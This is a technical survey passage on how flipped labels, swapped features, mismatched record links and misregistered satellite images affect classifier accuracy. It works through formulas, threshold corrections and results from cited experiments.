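Four observations are enough to show how this happens. Two simple rules give the outputs (1, 0) for observation A, (0.01, 0.05) for B, and (0.01, −0.01) for both C and D. All four belong to the class with positive scores, and the other class can be their mirror image. With clean labels, a large enough weight on the first rule gives every observation a confidently correct score. Now suppose that each observation occurs many times and that 10% of the labels are flipped. A large weight on the first rule is then penalized heavily, because one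 in ten copies of A counts as a confident mistake. LogitBoost's penalty is lowest when this weight is about 2.3, which adds only 0.023 to the scores of B, C and D. The second rule raises B's score five times as much as it lowers C's or D's, so it gets a weight of about 19. B's score rises to 0.96, but the scores of C and D fall to −0.16, which puts them in the wrong class and makes half of the predictions wrong.

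The Bayes rule is unchanged here, since 90% of the labels at every point are correct. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) raised the question of whether such failures come from the penalty, the algorithm or the combination. In this example the failure comes from the combination, because counting errors instead of adding up penalties would give the right weights, and so would keeping the penalty but adding a separate rule for each observation.

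Later papers have often overstated the theorem. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects citations of it, including one that calls any method that uses a convex penalty inherently unsuited to random label noise. Support vector machines are a counterexample. Their penalty is convex, but Cannings and colleagues proved that they are consistent under uniform flipping if the kernel is flexible enough.

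One response was to give up convexity. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experimental evidence that BrownBoost, whose penalty is not convex, withstands random flips. Another was to use symmetric penalties, for which the penalties under the two possible labels always add up to a constant c. If the penalty under the correct label is L, the expected penalty after flipping is

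(1 − ε)L + ε(c − L) = (1 − 2ε)L + εc.

Flipping rescales the penalty and adds a constant, so the same weights minimize it. The "unhinged" penalty 1 − z has this property and is convex, but the theorem does not apply to it because the penalty has no lower bound.

Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, note that penalties with this kind of robustness can give poor accuracy even on clean data, and that their guarantees assume very large samples. Mazuelas and Álvarez's own method minimizes the highest error rate over all distributions that roughly match the training data, and its guarantees cover finite samples and any pattern of wrong labels.

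### Recent experiments

Khan and Abusager trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000 unaltered ones. The images came from two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Classifier and data | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
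| Linear support vector machine, digits | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Random forest, digits | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Logistic regression, clothing | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Linear support vector machine, clothing | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Random forest, clothing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

All these rates are far below the tipping point of 90%, so the Bayes rule is unchanged. The linear methods have one weight per pixel for each of the ten classes, or 784 weights per class. That is almost as many weights in total as there are training images, so these methods can probably fit individual false labels. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, has losses about as small as the chance variation in a test on 2,000 images, so it means little that some of them shrink at higher flipping rates.

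Random forests did much worse in a study of malicious software. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, trained ten models to assign about 8,000 programs to seven families and flipped 10% to 100% of the labels in each family. The random forest's accuracy fell almost in a straight line until about 60% of the labels were flipped. A support vector machine's accuracy barely changed until more than 60% were flipped, and collapsed after 70%. The tipping point for seven classes is 85.7%, but an earlier collapse is expected in a finite sample because the right class's lead becomes too small to detect before that point.

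The neural networks in this study also differed widely in robustness. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network given word-frequency features of the program code, was slightly more robust than the support vector machine. The performance of a convolutional network given the same programs as 64 × 64 images declined about as fast as that of the random forest. The random forest was the most robust method in one study and among the least robust in the other, so the type of method does not reliably predict how much harm flipped labels will do.

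Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of data tables. Given a new table in which some rows are labelled, they predict the missing labels without further training. In *TabPFN*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the model of that name on two artificial problems from Cannings and colleagues, with five features, flip rates of 10% to 40%, and 1,000 repetitions. With 30% of the labels flipped, TabPFN nearly matched the Bayes rule once it had 5,000 or more training observations. Linear discriminant analysis showed no robustness in the problem with classes of 90% and 10%, as the theory predicts. For small training sets, TabPFN did much worse at 40% than at 30%. This may be because the variance factor rises from 6.25 to 25, so the same reliability takes about four times as many labels.

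In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) flipped up to 35% of the labels in artificial two-class tables with 6,000 rows and 16 features, only two of them informative. TabPFN's ROC-AUC did not fall. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a random member of one class a higher score than a random member of the other, so it depends only on the order of the scores. It is a lenient test here because uniform flipping pulls every probability toward one half but keeps them in the same order.

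A test on real data gave a similar result. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports replacing up to 50% of the training labels with random ones in six two-class data sets that had little noise of their own. This is the redraw variant, in which a new label can match the original, so at most about 25% of the labels were wrong. The performance of the foundation models TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5 tended to drop less than that of methods based on decision trees.

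A classifier can also stay accurate while losing other abilities. Barreto de Farias and de Castro tested a method that returns a set of plausible classes and abstains when none fits. The sets included the right class at about the target rate or higher up to roughly 40% noise. But in all three experiments, the method's ability to abstain on observations from unknown classes dropped sharply within the first 10% of noise.

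### What flipped test labels do

In the two-bell example, flipped test labels made an unchanged rule look worse, and a short formula gives the size of this effect for any classifier. Let a be the true accuracy with two classes, and let ρ be the share of test labels that someone has flipped at random. A correct prediction counts as correct if its label was left alone, and a wrong prediction counts as correct if its label was flipped. The measured accuracy is therefore

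(1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a) = (1 − 2ρ)a + ρ.

At a flip rate of ρ = 10%, a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% appears to have 86%, a drop of 9 points, while one with 60% appears to have 58%, a drop of 2. The drop is ρ(2a − 1), where a is the accuracy on clean data. It depends only on ρ and a, so it does not measure how well the learning method copes with bad training labels.

If ρ is known, the experimenter can recover the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). Even without knowing ρ, the experimenter can rank classifiers on a large enough test set, because flipping shrinks all the differences in accuracy between them by the same factor. Cannings and colleagues use this to justify choosing settings such as k by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data for testing) on flipped labels, with no correction.

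The formula can also show whether an experimenter flipped training labels or test labels. Bhargava and Stamp write in one sentence that they flipped labels in the test set, but in others that they flipped them in the training set. With seven classes, a wrong prediction matches a flipped label only one time in six, so flipping 60% of the test labels would have cut the support vector machine's measured accuracy from about 96% to about 39%. The measured accuracy barely changed, so the test labels must have been clean.

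## What changes when only one class is mislabelled?

When all the wrong labels fall in one class, the classifier learns to predict that class too rarely, and more data does not remove the bias. In the two-bell example, relabeling 40% of one class lowers accuracy by 7 points even with unlimited training data, whereas global flipping with the same number of wrong labels does not lower it.

### Errors that run one way

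In class-restricted flipping with two classes, a random share ρ of class 1 gets the label 0, while all true members of class 0 keep their label. The mislabelled share of the whole training set is therefore πρ, where π is the prior probability of class 1.

Many real mistakes in labels affect mainly one class. A doctor who overlooks a tumor records a sick patient as healthy, and the opposite mistake is much rarer once a biopsy has confirmed the diagnosis. A bank's records list only the fraud that somebody detected, so undetected fraud is recorded as legitimate. The positive labels are then reliable, but the negatives include cases that nobody detected. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a form of positive-unlabeled learning, in which some cases are known to be positive and the rest could belong to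 either class.

When only one class is mislabelled, no flips in the other direction offset the errors, which is partly why this recipe is the unfavorable case among those of Yan and colleagues. In the earlier example of 55 votes against 45, the larger class kept its lead after 10% of the labels in each class were flipped. Flipping 10% in the larger class alone puts it behind by 49.5 to 50.5, which reverses the decision.

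### How far the cut moves

Let p be the true probability of class 1 at some point in the feature space. An observation there has label 1 only if it belongs to class 1 and kept its label, which has probability (1 − ρ)p. The Bayes rule for the flipped data predicts class 1 where this exceeds one half, or

p > 1/(2(1 − ρ)).

The rule predicts class 1 only when the true probability of class 1 exceeds 62.5% at ρ = 20%, or 83.3% at ρ = 40%. At ρ = 50% the probability would have to exceed 100%, so the rule never predicts class 1. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive the general version, in which each class has its own flip rate.

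In the two-bell example, let class 1 be the bell with mean +1. Class 1 is e^(2x) times as likely as class 0 at the point x, and the condition above requires this ratio to exceed 1/(1 − 2ρ). The cut therefore moves from 0 to

x = −½ ln(1 − 2ρ).

For ρ = 20%, this gives −½ ln 0.6 = 0.26. The error on class 0 falls to 10.5% and the error on class 1 rises to 22.8%. The average is 16.6%, which is 0.8 points above the lowest possible error.

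| Share of class 1 relabeled | Share of all labels wrong | Cut | Error on class 0 | Error on class 1 | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 points |
| 10% | 5% | 0.11 | 13.3% | 18.7% | 0.15 points |
| 20% | 10% | 0.26 | 10.5% | 22.8% | 0.8 points |
| 30% | 15% | 0.46 | 7.2% | 29.4% | 2.5 points |
| 40% | 20% | 0.80 | 3.6% | 42.3% | 7.0 points |
| 45% | 22.5% | 1.15 | 1.6% | 56.0% | 12.9 points |
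| 50% | 25% | None | 0% | 100% | 34.1 points |

The loss grows slowly at first, then so fast that raising the mislabelled share of the class from 45% to 50% adds more loss than all the earlier increases combined. The final loss of 34.1 points is slightly above the limit of 33.3 points that ε/(1 − ε) gives when 25% of the whole set is mislabelled, because that limit assumes errors do not depend on class.

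At 10%, the highest rate that Yan and colleagues tried, the loss in this example is 0.8 points if the rate is a share of the whole training set and 0.15 points if it is a share of the affected class. Mislabelling only one class is worse than global flipping, but 0.8 points is still far below the 20-point loss that the same number of errors could cause in the worst placement.

The shape of the curve depends on how much the classes overlap. If they do not overlap, p is 0 or 1 everywhere, so the cut passes no observations while ρ is below 50%. A consistent classifier therefore loses no accuracy until ρ reaches 50%, where it suddenly misclassifies the whole mislabelled class.

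### What overall accuracy hides

Recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier classifies correctly. In the two-bell example at ρ = 40%, recall for class 1 drops by 26 points, from 84.1% to 57.7%. Recall for class 0 rises from 84.1% to 96.4%, so overall accuracy falls by only 7 points.

The difference is larger when the affected class is rare, as fraud and most diseases are. In the earlier example with classes of 90% and 10%, if class 1 is the rare one, training on clean data gives 93.0% accuracy and 46.1% recall for class 1. Relabeling 40% of class 1 lowers accuracy only to 91.7%, but recall falls to 18.3%. At ρ = 50%, the classifier finds no members of class 1 and is still 90% accurate.

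One alternative is to minimize the balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates. Menon and colleagues prove that the same rule minimizes it on clean and on flipped data, so the analyst does not need to know ρ. The rule predicts class 1 wherever the probability of class 1 exceeds that class's share of the data. One-sided flipping multiplies both numbers by 1 − ρ, so the comparison does not change. With class 1 at 10% of the data, the rule puts the cut at 0 for every ρ below 100% and correctly classifies 84.1% of class 1. But it does not maximize overall accuracy, because it also misclassifies 15.9% of the much larger class 0, which makes the overall error 15.9% instead of 7.0%.

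One-sided flips also keep the observations in the same order, so ROC-AUC is again too lenient a test. It can stay unchanged even at a flip rate where the classifier never predicts class 1.

### Repairing the rule when the flip rate is known

Because flipping doesn't change how points rank by their probability of being in class 1, the analyst can repair the classifier by moving its decision threshold. A method that estimates probabilities from the flipped labels approximates (1 − ρ)p, and p exceeds one half exactly where this estimate exceeds (1 − ρ)/2. At ρ = 40%, the analyst should predict class 1 whenever the estimate is above 30% rather than 50%. In the two-bell example, this returns the cut to 0 and the error to 15.9%. The repair also works when ρ is above 50%, as long as some members of class 1 keep their label.

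If a share ρ₁ of class 1 and a share ρ₀ of class 0 have the wrong label, Natarajan and colleagues show that the right threshold is

(1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2,

provided the two rates add up to less than 1. Only the difference between the rates counts. When they are equal the threshold is one half, which is why global flipping needs no repair.

Some methods, such as the standard support vector machine, do not estimate probabilities. For these, Natarajan and colleagues weight mistakes by label during training. With one-sided flips, a mistake on an observation labeled 1 gets the weight (1 + ρ)/2, and a mistake on one labeled 0 gets (1 − ρ)/2. At ρ = 40%, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

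They also offer a corrected penalty. Let L₁ and L₀ be the penalties for a prediction when the label is 1 or 0, and let ρ be the probability that a true member of class 1 is labelled 0. Observations labelled 0 keep the penalty L₀, while those labelled 1 get (L₁ − ρL₀)/(1 − ρ). The expected penalty for a true member of class 1 is then ρL₀ + (L₁ − ρL₀) = L₁, the same as with clean labels.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the corrected penalty on six small data sets, once with 20% of the labels flipped in each class and once with 30% flipped in one class and 10% in the other. Accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points between the two settings on five of the sets, but on the thyroid data it was 87.8% with equal rates and 80.3% with unequal ones. They describe the accuracies as similar in all six. The thyroid set has only 215 observations and they averaged over three splits, so chance may explain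 much of the gap.

Menon and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in only one class of Spambase, a collection of emails. With the threshold corrected, the error rose from 6.5% to 6.9%. This is weak evidence for the correction, because flipping so few labels might have done little damage anyway. In a harder test, they flipped 20% of one class and 40% of the other. The error was 10.3% using the true flip rates and 10.8% using estimated ones. Correcting the threshold does not restore the information lost to wrong labels, so some loss remains in a finite sample.

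The estimates came from the flipped data alone. If some observations certainly belong to class 1, a share 1 − ρ of observations like them still have label 1. The highest predicted probability of label 1 should therefore be about 1 − ρ. Menon and colleagues warn that this method needs a flexible model, since a linear logistic regression can predict probabilities close to 1 whatever the labels are. They also suggest using the 99th percentile instead of the maximum, which a single outlier can distort.

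A rough estimate of ρ is often enough. If the true ρ in the two-bell example is 40% and the analyst assumes 30%, the cut is at 0.17 and the loss is 0.3 points instead of 7.0.

### Pairwise flips among many classes

With more than two classes, the damage depends on which wrong labels the flipped members get. The tipping point for ten classes falls from 90% to 50% if all the flipped members of a class get the same wrong label.

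Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe such errors with a matrix T, whose entries give the probability that a member of one class gets the label of another. They argue that this suits narrow categories such as dog breeds, which non-experts confuse regardless of the picture. A standard test based on their work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. It relabels some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes, some deer as horses, some cats as dogs and some dogs as cats.

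The stated rate normally applies to each affected class, and the number of affected classes varies. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) flips 40% of the labels in each of five CIFAR-10 classes, which makes 20.1% of all labels wrong. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, it flips 40% of the labels in every class, which makes 39.9% of all labels wrong.

Suppose a photograph is a truck with probability p and an automobile with probability q. If a fraction ρ of truck labels are flipped to "automobile", the photograph is labelled "truck" with probability (1 − ρ)p and "automobile" with probability q + ρp. "Truck" remains the more likely label only if (1 − 2ρ)p > q. At ρ = 40%, a truck must be more than five times as likely as an automobile, the same ratio as in the two-class formula. Swapping cat and dog labels at equal rates favors neither class, but above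 50% it reverses which label is more likely.

If T is known, the network can learn the true classes from the flipped labels. In the forward correction of Patrini and colleagues, the network predicts the true class, and T converts this prediction into probabilities for the recorded label. At ρ = 40%, a prediction of 90% truck and 10% automobile becomes 54% and 46%. Training compares the converted probabilities with the recorded labels, so predicting truck is penalized less when a truck is mislabelled as an automobile. The backward correction uses the inverse of T to extend the corrected penalty of Natarajan and colleagues to many classes. The inverse exists for one-way flips at any rate below 100%, but not when half of the cats and half of the dogs swap labels, because the labels then cannot distinguish cats from dogs. In the experiments of Patrini and colleagues, the forward correction did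 better than the backward one, and the main obstacle was estimating T.

### Uniform and pairwise flips side by side

Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, ran both kinds of flipping on CIFAR-10. They trained small networks on 45,000 photographs, each represented by 512 fixed features from a network trained earlier on other images, and tested them on 10,000 photographs with clean labels. Their uniform version redraws labels from all ten classes, including the right one. Their pairwise version affects four classes, since cats are relabelled as dogs but dogs keep their label. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs with cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classification networks.

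| Stated rate | Wrong labels, uniform | Accuracy, uniform | Wrong labels, pairwise | Accuracy, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 86.7% | 4% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 86.2% | 8% | 85.5% |
| 30% | 27% | 85.6% | 12% | 83.0% |
| 40% | 36% | 84.8% | 16% | 78.4% |
| 60% | 54% | 81.2% | 24% | 63.6% |

At a stated rate of 40%, pairwise flipping produced fewer than half as many wrong labels as uniform flipping but left accuracy 6.4 points lower. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) attributes the greater difficulty to wrong labels that look plausible. The margin between the correct label and each wrong one also matters. When exactly 40% of trucks are mislabelled and the errors are spread over nine classes, 60% of trucks are still labelled "truck" and only about 4.4% carry any given wrong label. When all the errors go to "automobile", the margin shrinks to 60% against 40%, and the classifier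 starts labelling ambiguous trucks as automobiles well before half the truck labels are wrong.

Leeney and colleagues also tested a method that learns a model of the label errors during training. At a pairwise rate of 40%, it correctly identified which class the flipped labels had been changed to for all four classes, and it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 81.4%. At 60%, the gain was only 0.6 points. Above 50%, most trucks are labelled "automobile", and nothing in the data shows that the majority label is wrong.

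Networks trained directly on the photographs can give the opposite ranking. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), a network trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 reached 90.4% accuracy with clean labels, 73.6% with 40% pairwise flips and 58.1% with 40% uniform flips. Memorization probably explains this. Lienen and Hüllermeier (2023) show in *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* that such networks first classify most mislabeled photographs correctly and later memorize the wrong labels. Uniform flipping gives them more wrong labels to memorize because it affects all ten classes.

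Penalties designed to resist memorization restore the order that the theory predicts, with pairwise flips reducing accuracy more than uniform flips. In the same comparison, the most accurate penalty reached 87.6% accuracy under 40% uniform flips and 81.1% under 40% pairwise flips. Reducing memorization recovers most of the accuracy lost to uniform flips, but it cannot remove the bias that one-way flips introduce into the labels.

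## What does feature swapping imitate, and how does it act?

Feature swapping imitates mis-registration. When a satellite image is shifted one pixel too far east, every position on the land-use map gets the measurements of the ground just west of it. Pixels on the western edge of a cornfield are then labeled "corn" but have the greenness readings of the neighboring rice field.

Yan and colleagues' recipe creates the same kind of error in any table of data. It replaces the features of a randomly chosen share ε of the training observations with those of randomly chosen donor observations. The donors keep their own features, so some measurements appear twice in the training set and others disappear.

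### Why swapping features is like redrawing labels

The new features of a picked observation come from a random donor, so they are unrelated to its label. Among the picked observations that receive the features x, the share with label 1 is therefore π, the prior of class 1, whatever x is. The features as a whole keep their distribution, since every new set of values is a genuine one. If class 1 has probability p at some point in the clean data, its probability in the contaminated data is

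(1 − ε)p + επ.

Feature swapping has the same effect as a careless annotator who labels a share ε of the pixels at random without looking at them, in proportion to how common each class is. Both errors lead to the same distribution of training data, so they reduce any learning method's accuracy by the same amount, whether the method is consistent or not, apart from the slight effect of the duplicated measurements.

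With two equally common classes, swapping is equivalent to global flipping at a rate of ε/2, because half of the picked observations get features from their own class. A consistent classifier with a large training set therefore loses no accuracy.

If the classes are unequal, swapping pulls every probability toward π instead of ½, which puts the rare class at a disadvantage. The Bayes rule for the contaminated data predicts class 1 only where

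p > (½ − επ)/(1 − ε).

For π = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.49/0.9 = 0.544. The extra 4.4 points come from the unequal class sizes. In a sample of 1,000 observations with 100 in the rare class, the experimenter picks about 10 rare observations and 90 common ones. About nine of the 10 get features from the common class, and about nine of the 90 get features from the rare class. Nine wrong labels matter much more among the 100 sets of rare-class features than among the 900 sets of common-class features.

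The table applies this to the earlier example with classes of 90% and 10% and means of −1 and +1.

| Share of observations swapped | Probability needed to predict the rare class | Recall of the rare class | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 46.1% | 0 points |
| 10% | 54.4% | 42.6% | 0.03 points |
| 20% | 60% | 38.2% | 0.1 points |
| 30% | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 90% | 11.6% | 1.9 points |

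Above a swapping rate of 55.6%, the rule never predicts the rare class. As with class-restricted flipping, overall accuracy reflects little of the damage. The repair is also similar, in that an analyst who knows ε can lower the threshold for the estimated probability from ½ to (1 − ε)/2 + επ, which is 46% at ε = 10%. Swapping does not change the training labels, so the analyst can get π from them.

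With more than two classes, the probability p of each class becomes (1 − ε)p + επ, where π is that class's prior. If rice covers 40% of the pixels and rye 5%, then at a swapping rate of 10%, rye comes out as more probable than rice only where its true probability is more than 3.9 percentage points higher than rice's.

### Swapping one column at a time

The experimenter can also swap a single feature, replacing one value in a row of the table with a value from the same column in another row. In a table of people's heights and weights, this may pair a newborn's height with an adult's weight. Swapping whole observations never creates such combinations, because the features always come from one real person.

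Feature combinations that never occur in clean data do little harm to a flexible classifier, since no test observation lies near them. Swapped values cause errors when the new combination can also occur in clean data. Suppose an observation belongs to class 1 exactly when two yes-or-no features agree, and yes and no are equally common. Swapping the second feature in 10% of the rows changes its value in about half of them. About 5% of the rows then contradict the rule, as if the experimenter had flipped 5% of the labels.

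Practitioners who train neural networks on tables also add such errors on purpose, but to raise accuracy rather than to measure its loss. They call the errors swap noise. Commonly, they overwrite randomly selected cells and train the network to restore the original values. Each false value is plausible for its column, so the network can detect it only by comparing it with the rest of the row, and it learns how the columns are related by doing so. The network can then be used as the starting point for a classifier.

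Permutation importance uses the same operation to measure how much a trained model depends on a feature. The analyst shuffles one column of the test data, leaves the model unchanged and records the drop in accuracy. Shuffling the only feature in the two-bell example lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 50%, which gives an importance of 34.1 points.

Shuffling a column breaks its link to the other columns, which can make these numbers misleading. Suppose the table contains the feature twice and the model predicts the second class when the two copies add up to more than 0. Shuffling one copy lowers accuracy by 13.1 points, although deleting that column and retraining would not lower it at all. The two copies are always equal in the clean data but not in the shuffled data, so the test measures how the model behaves on impossible observations.

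### Mismatched records

Organizations often have to join two files about the same people without a shared identification number. For example, a hospital may have patients' test results while a death register has their outcomes. Record linkage matches entries by comparing names, birth dates and similar details. If it joins entries for two different people, one person's features get the other's label.

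Slawski, West and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Regression with Mismatched Data Based on Mixture Modeling*, describe a linked file as a mixture of correct and mismatched pairs, where the two halves of a mismatched pair are independent. For a yes-or-no outcome, this gives the same formula as feature swapping, (1 − ε)p + επ, where ε is the mismatch rate.

Slawski and colleagues simulated mismatched records and fitted a logistic regression to a yes-or-no outcome. When they ignored the mismatches, the four coefficients shrank by 8% to 14% on average with 5% of the records mismatched, and by 40% to 55% with 30% mismatched. Smaller coefficients do not necessarily reduce accuracy, because the boundary between the classes stays in place if they all shrink in the same proportion. Giving less weight to records that looked mismatched improved the estimates only moderately. As the mismatch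 rate rose to 30%, the corrected estimates became up to 2.5 times as variable. About half of the mismatched records still had the right outcome by chance, so little in the data distinguished them from correct ones.

The mismatch rate depends on how strict the linkage is. When Slawski and colleagues linked temporary and regular nursing licenses in Washington State, they estimated that 0.4% to 1.0% of the links were false if names had to match exactly, and 3.7% to 8.1% if similar names were enough. But strict rules miss more true matches. *Impact of linkage level on inferences from big data analyses* describes linking the records of 916,854 Korean cancer patients by sex, name and date of birth. Only 0.2% were false matches, but 28.7% of the patients had no match. Feature swapping does not imitate these missing records, and they can bias a training set if some kinds of people are harder to link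 than others.

Real mismatches also differ from swaps in the choice of donor. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* reports a manual check of patients linked between two Los Angeles health systems. The false matches included twins and people with similar common names who shared a birth date. Such donors are the patient's age and often the same sex, and a twin may share much of the patient's medical history. Slawski and colleagues found that similar donors do less harm. In a simulation with count outcomes and 10% mismatches, ignoring the errors shrank the slope by 23% if the donors were random, but by only 12% if they came from groups with correlated feature values.

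In one of their real examples, mismatched records also appeared to lower agreement less than random donors would have. They compared what older Americans said about nursing home stays with linked insurance claims, using 300 records with correct links and 59 with probable mismatches. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for the correct records and 0.61 for all 359. Random donors would have lowered it by about 16%, the share of mismatches, to 0.55. With only 59 probable mismatches, chance could explain the difference, and some of those links may have been correct.

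The files can also divide the features between them. Slawski (2025), in *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error*, studied how the estimate of a treatment's effect changes with which variables are in the second file. If that file contains only the outcomes, a mismatch rate of 10% shrinks the estimated effect by 10%, which agrees with the formula for swapping. If it contains both the treatment and the outcome, a mismatch replaces only the patient's background characteristics. The bias then depends on how those characteristics influenced the choice of treatment, and disappears if every patient had the same chance of being treated. In a contamination test, this kind of mismatch corresponds to swapping a block of columns and leaving the others correct.

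### How far out of place are real images?

Satellite images are misaligned because of errors in the satellite's estimated position, the correction for terrain, and the reference points on the ground. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) list several documented cases in *Self-Calibrating Dense Displacement Fields for Reliable Co-Registration of Large Optical Satellite Imagery*. Landsat-8 and Sentinel-2 images were temporarily misaligned by up to 38 meters, almost four of Sentinel-2's smallest pixels. Pairs of Sentinel-2 images from different orbits differed by up to 2.8 pixels. A product that combines images from both satellites still had errors of 6 to 19 meters after a dedicated alignment step.

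The spectral bands within one image usually align much better. Each band records light in one range of wavelengths, and small offsets arise because the detectors for different bands view the same spot at slightly different times and angles. *RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) compared two near-infrared bands of Sentinel-2 and found typical offsets of 0.02 to 0.05 pixels. Misaligned bands resemble single-column swaps, because only some of a pixel's features come from the wrong place.

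Medical images have the same problem when the labels come from another kind of image. *AI in High-Frequency Micro-Ultrasound* describes a system that transfers the outlines of prostate tumors from tissue slides to ultrasound images. In 18 patients, matching landmarks were 2.84 mm apart on average. Shifting the outline of a round tumor 10 mm across by that distance would put about 36% of the area labeled as cancer outside the tumor. *Diffusion‐MRI‐Based Estimation of Cortical Architecture via Machine Learning (DECAM) in Primate Brains* warns that training on misaligned brain scans and tissue slices can link a point in one region of the cortex to the cell structure of another.

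More careful work still leaves some error. For *BRIGHT*, a 2025 collection of images of buildings damaged in disasters, several experts aligned radar and optical images by hand and checked each other's work in multiple rounds, but some misalignment remained.

### Field size and the share of wrong pixels

The same shift does more damage in small fields because a larger share of their pixels lies near a border. *Modeling Misregistration and Related Effects on Multispectral Classification* (Billingsley, 1982) models this with rectangular fields, typically twice as long as wide. The model groups pixels by how far their centers are from the border: at least two pixels inside the field, one and a half pixels inside, half a pixel inside, and half a pixel outside. Each group has its own probability of correct classification.

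Even in a perfectly aligned image, this probability falls toward the border because the sensor blurs the edge, spreading most of the change in brightness between two fields over about 1.5 pixels. A shift brings more of the neighboring field into the area under analysis. Billingsley found that the additional loss is roughly inversely proportional to the field's width. But if neighboring fields differ greatly in brightness, the model predicts no additional loss, because the blurred edge has already made those pixels unrecognizable.

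If a cornfield surrounded by other crops is 20 pixels wide and 40 long (200 by 400 meters with 10-meter pixels), it covers 800 pixels. When the image shifts one pixel east and one pixel north relative to the labels, 19 × 39 = 741 of those pixels still have measurements of corn. The other 59, or 7.4%, have measurements from neighboring fields, so their labels are wrong.

| Field size in pixels | Wrong pixels after a shift of 1 east and 1 north | Wrong pixels after a shift of 2 east and 2 north |
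|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10 | 28% | 52% |
| 10 × 20 | 14.5% | 28% |
| 20 × 40 | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| 100 × 200 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

To imitate the 7.4% with feature swapping, the experimenter must use a higher swapping rate, because some donors happen to have the right class. With five equally common crops, one random donor in five does, so the rate must be 7.4%/0.8 = 9.2%. With two equally common crops, it must be 14.8%, which is above the highest rate Yan and colleagues tried.

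### How much misalignment is acceptable?

Billingsley concluded that acceptable misalignment has no firm cutoff. An error of 0.5 to 0.7 pixels should satisfy most users who classify land, while those with high demands need 0.1 to 0.2 pixels. This analysis assumes that the training samples are accurate and the data are misaligned at the time of use. A contamination test assumes the reverse, so these tolerances do not directly apply to it.

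Faruk and colleagues also left the training data unchanged and shifted some of the bands in the test images. On average, the models lost 0.0% of their clean score with a shift of 0.3 pixels, 0.7% with one pixel and 2.1% with two. The losses varied widely between models and tasks, and the largest was 10.5%. *Impact of intraband misregistration on image classification*, by Narasimha Rao, Roy and Navalgund, reports that misalignment of the near-infrared band matters more than that of any other single band, but that misalignment among all the bands is even worse.

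Change detection requires much better alignment. It compares two images of the same place to find changes such as new buildings or cleared forest. Dai and Khorram (1998), in *The effects of image misregistration*, moved Landsat images out of alignment step by step and found that the images must align to within less than one-fifth of a pixel to keep the change detection error below 10%. If two images do not line up, the edge of an unchanged field can look like a change. Real changes usually affect only a small part of an image, so false ones along field edges can outnumber them.

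### What random donors get right and wrong

For two crops and a classifier that classifies each pixel separately, feature swapping can imitate a shift very well. Along any row of the image, borders from corn to rice alternate with borders from rice to corn. A shift therefore labels about as many corn measurements "rice" as rice measurements "corn", and swapping does the same. A shift puts all the wrong pixels along field edges, but if the measurements there are typical of their crop and the training set is large, only the number of wrong pairings affects such a classifier.

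With more crops, the choice of neighbor matters. Random donors come from every class in proportion to its size, but a rice farmer's neighbors may mostly grow corn. Errors from swaps between neighbors then resemble pairwise flips, which can reverse a decision at a lower error rate than errors spread over many classes.

Shifts by a fraction of a pixel also blend measurements, whereas feature swapping only exchanges them. A pixel that is half forest and half bare soil may be about as green as grassland, so the training set then has grassland-like measurements labeled "forest". With only two classes, blends can be less harmful than full swaps. In the two-bell example, a value halfway between the two means lies at 0, where the two classes are equally likely and a wrong label does almost no harm.

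Unlike simulated swaps, real errors are also correlated in space, and Yan and colleagues name this as a limitation of their model. Sun and colleagues rely on this correlation to find errors in their own measurements. The true displacement changes smoothly across an image, so they reject any measured displacement that does not fit those around it. Correlation also makes the number of wrong pixels less predictable. Among 1,000 training pixels at a contamination rate of 5%, this number typically deviates from 50 by 7 if the errors are independent, but by 22 if the pixels come in 100 blocks of ten that are entirely right or entirely wrong. Averaging over 100 random contaminations with independent swaps would not reveal this extra variation.

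Classifiers that use a pixel's surroundings can also learn a constant shift. *Exchange Is All You Need for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2026) trained and tested a neural network on pairs of images in which the second was shifted right by up to 8 pixels, using the same shift in training and testing. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas of change, divided by their combined area. With an 8-pixel shift, the score fell from 86.3% to 83.2% on LEVIR-CD, one of five data sets, and hardly changed on two others. On water images with 10-meter pixels, where 8 pixels is 80 meters, it fell from 84.6% to 70.2%.

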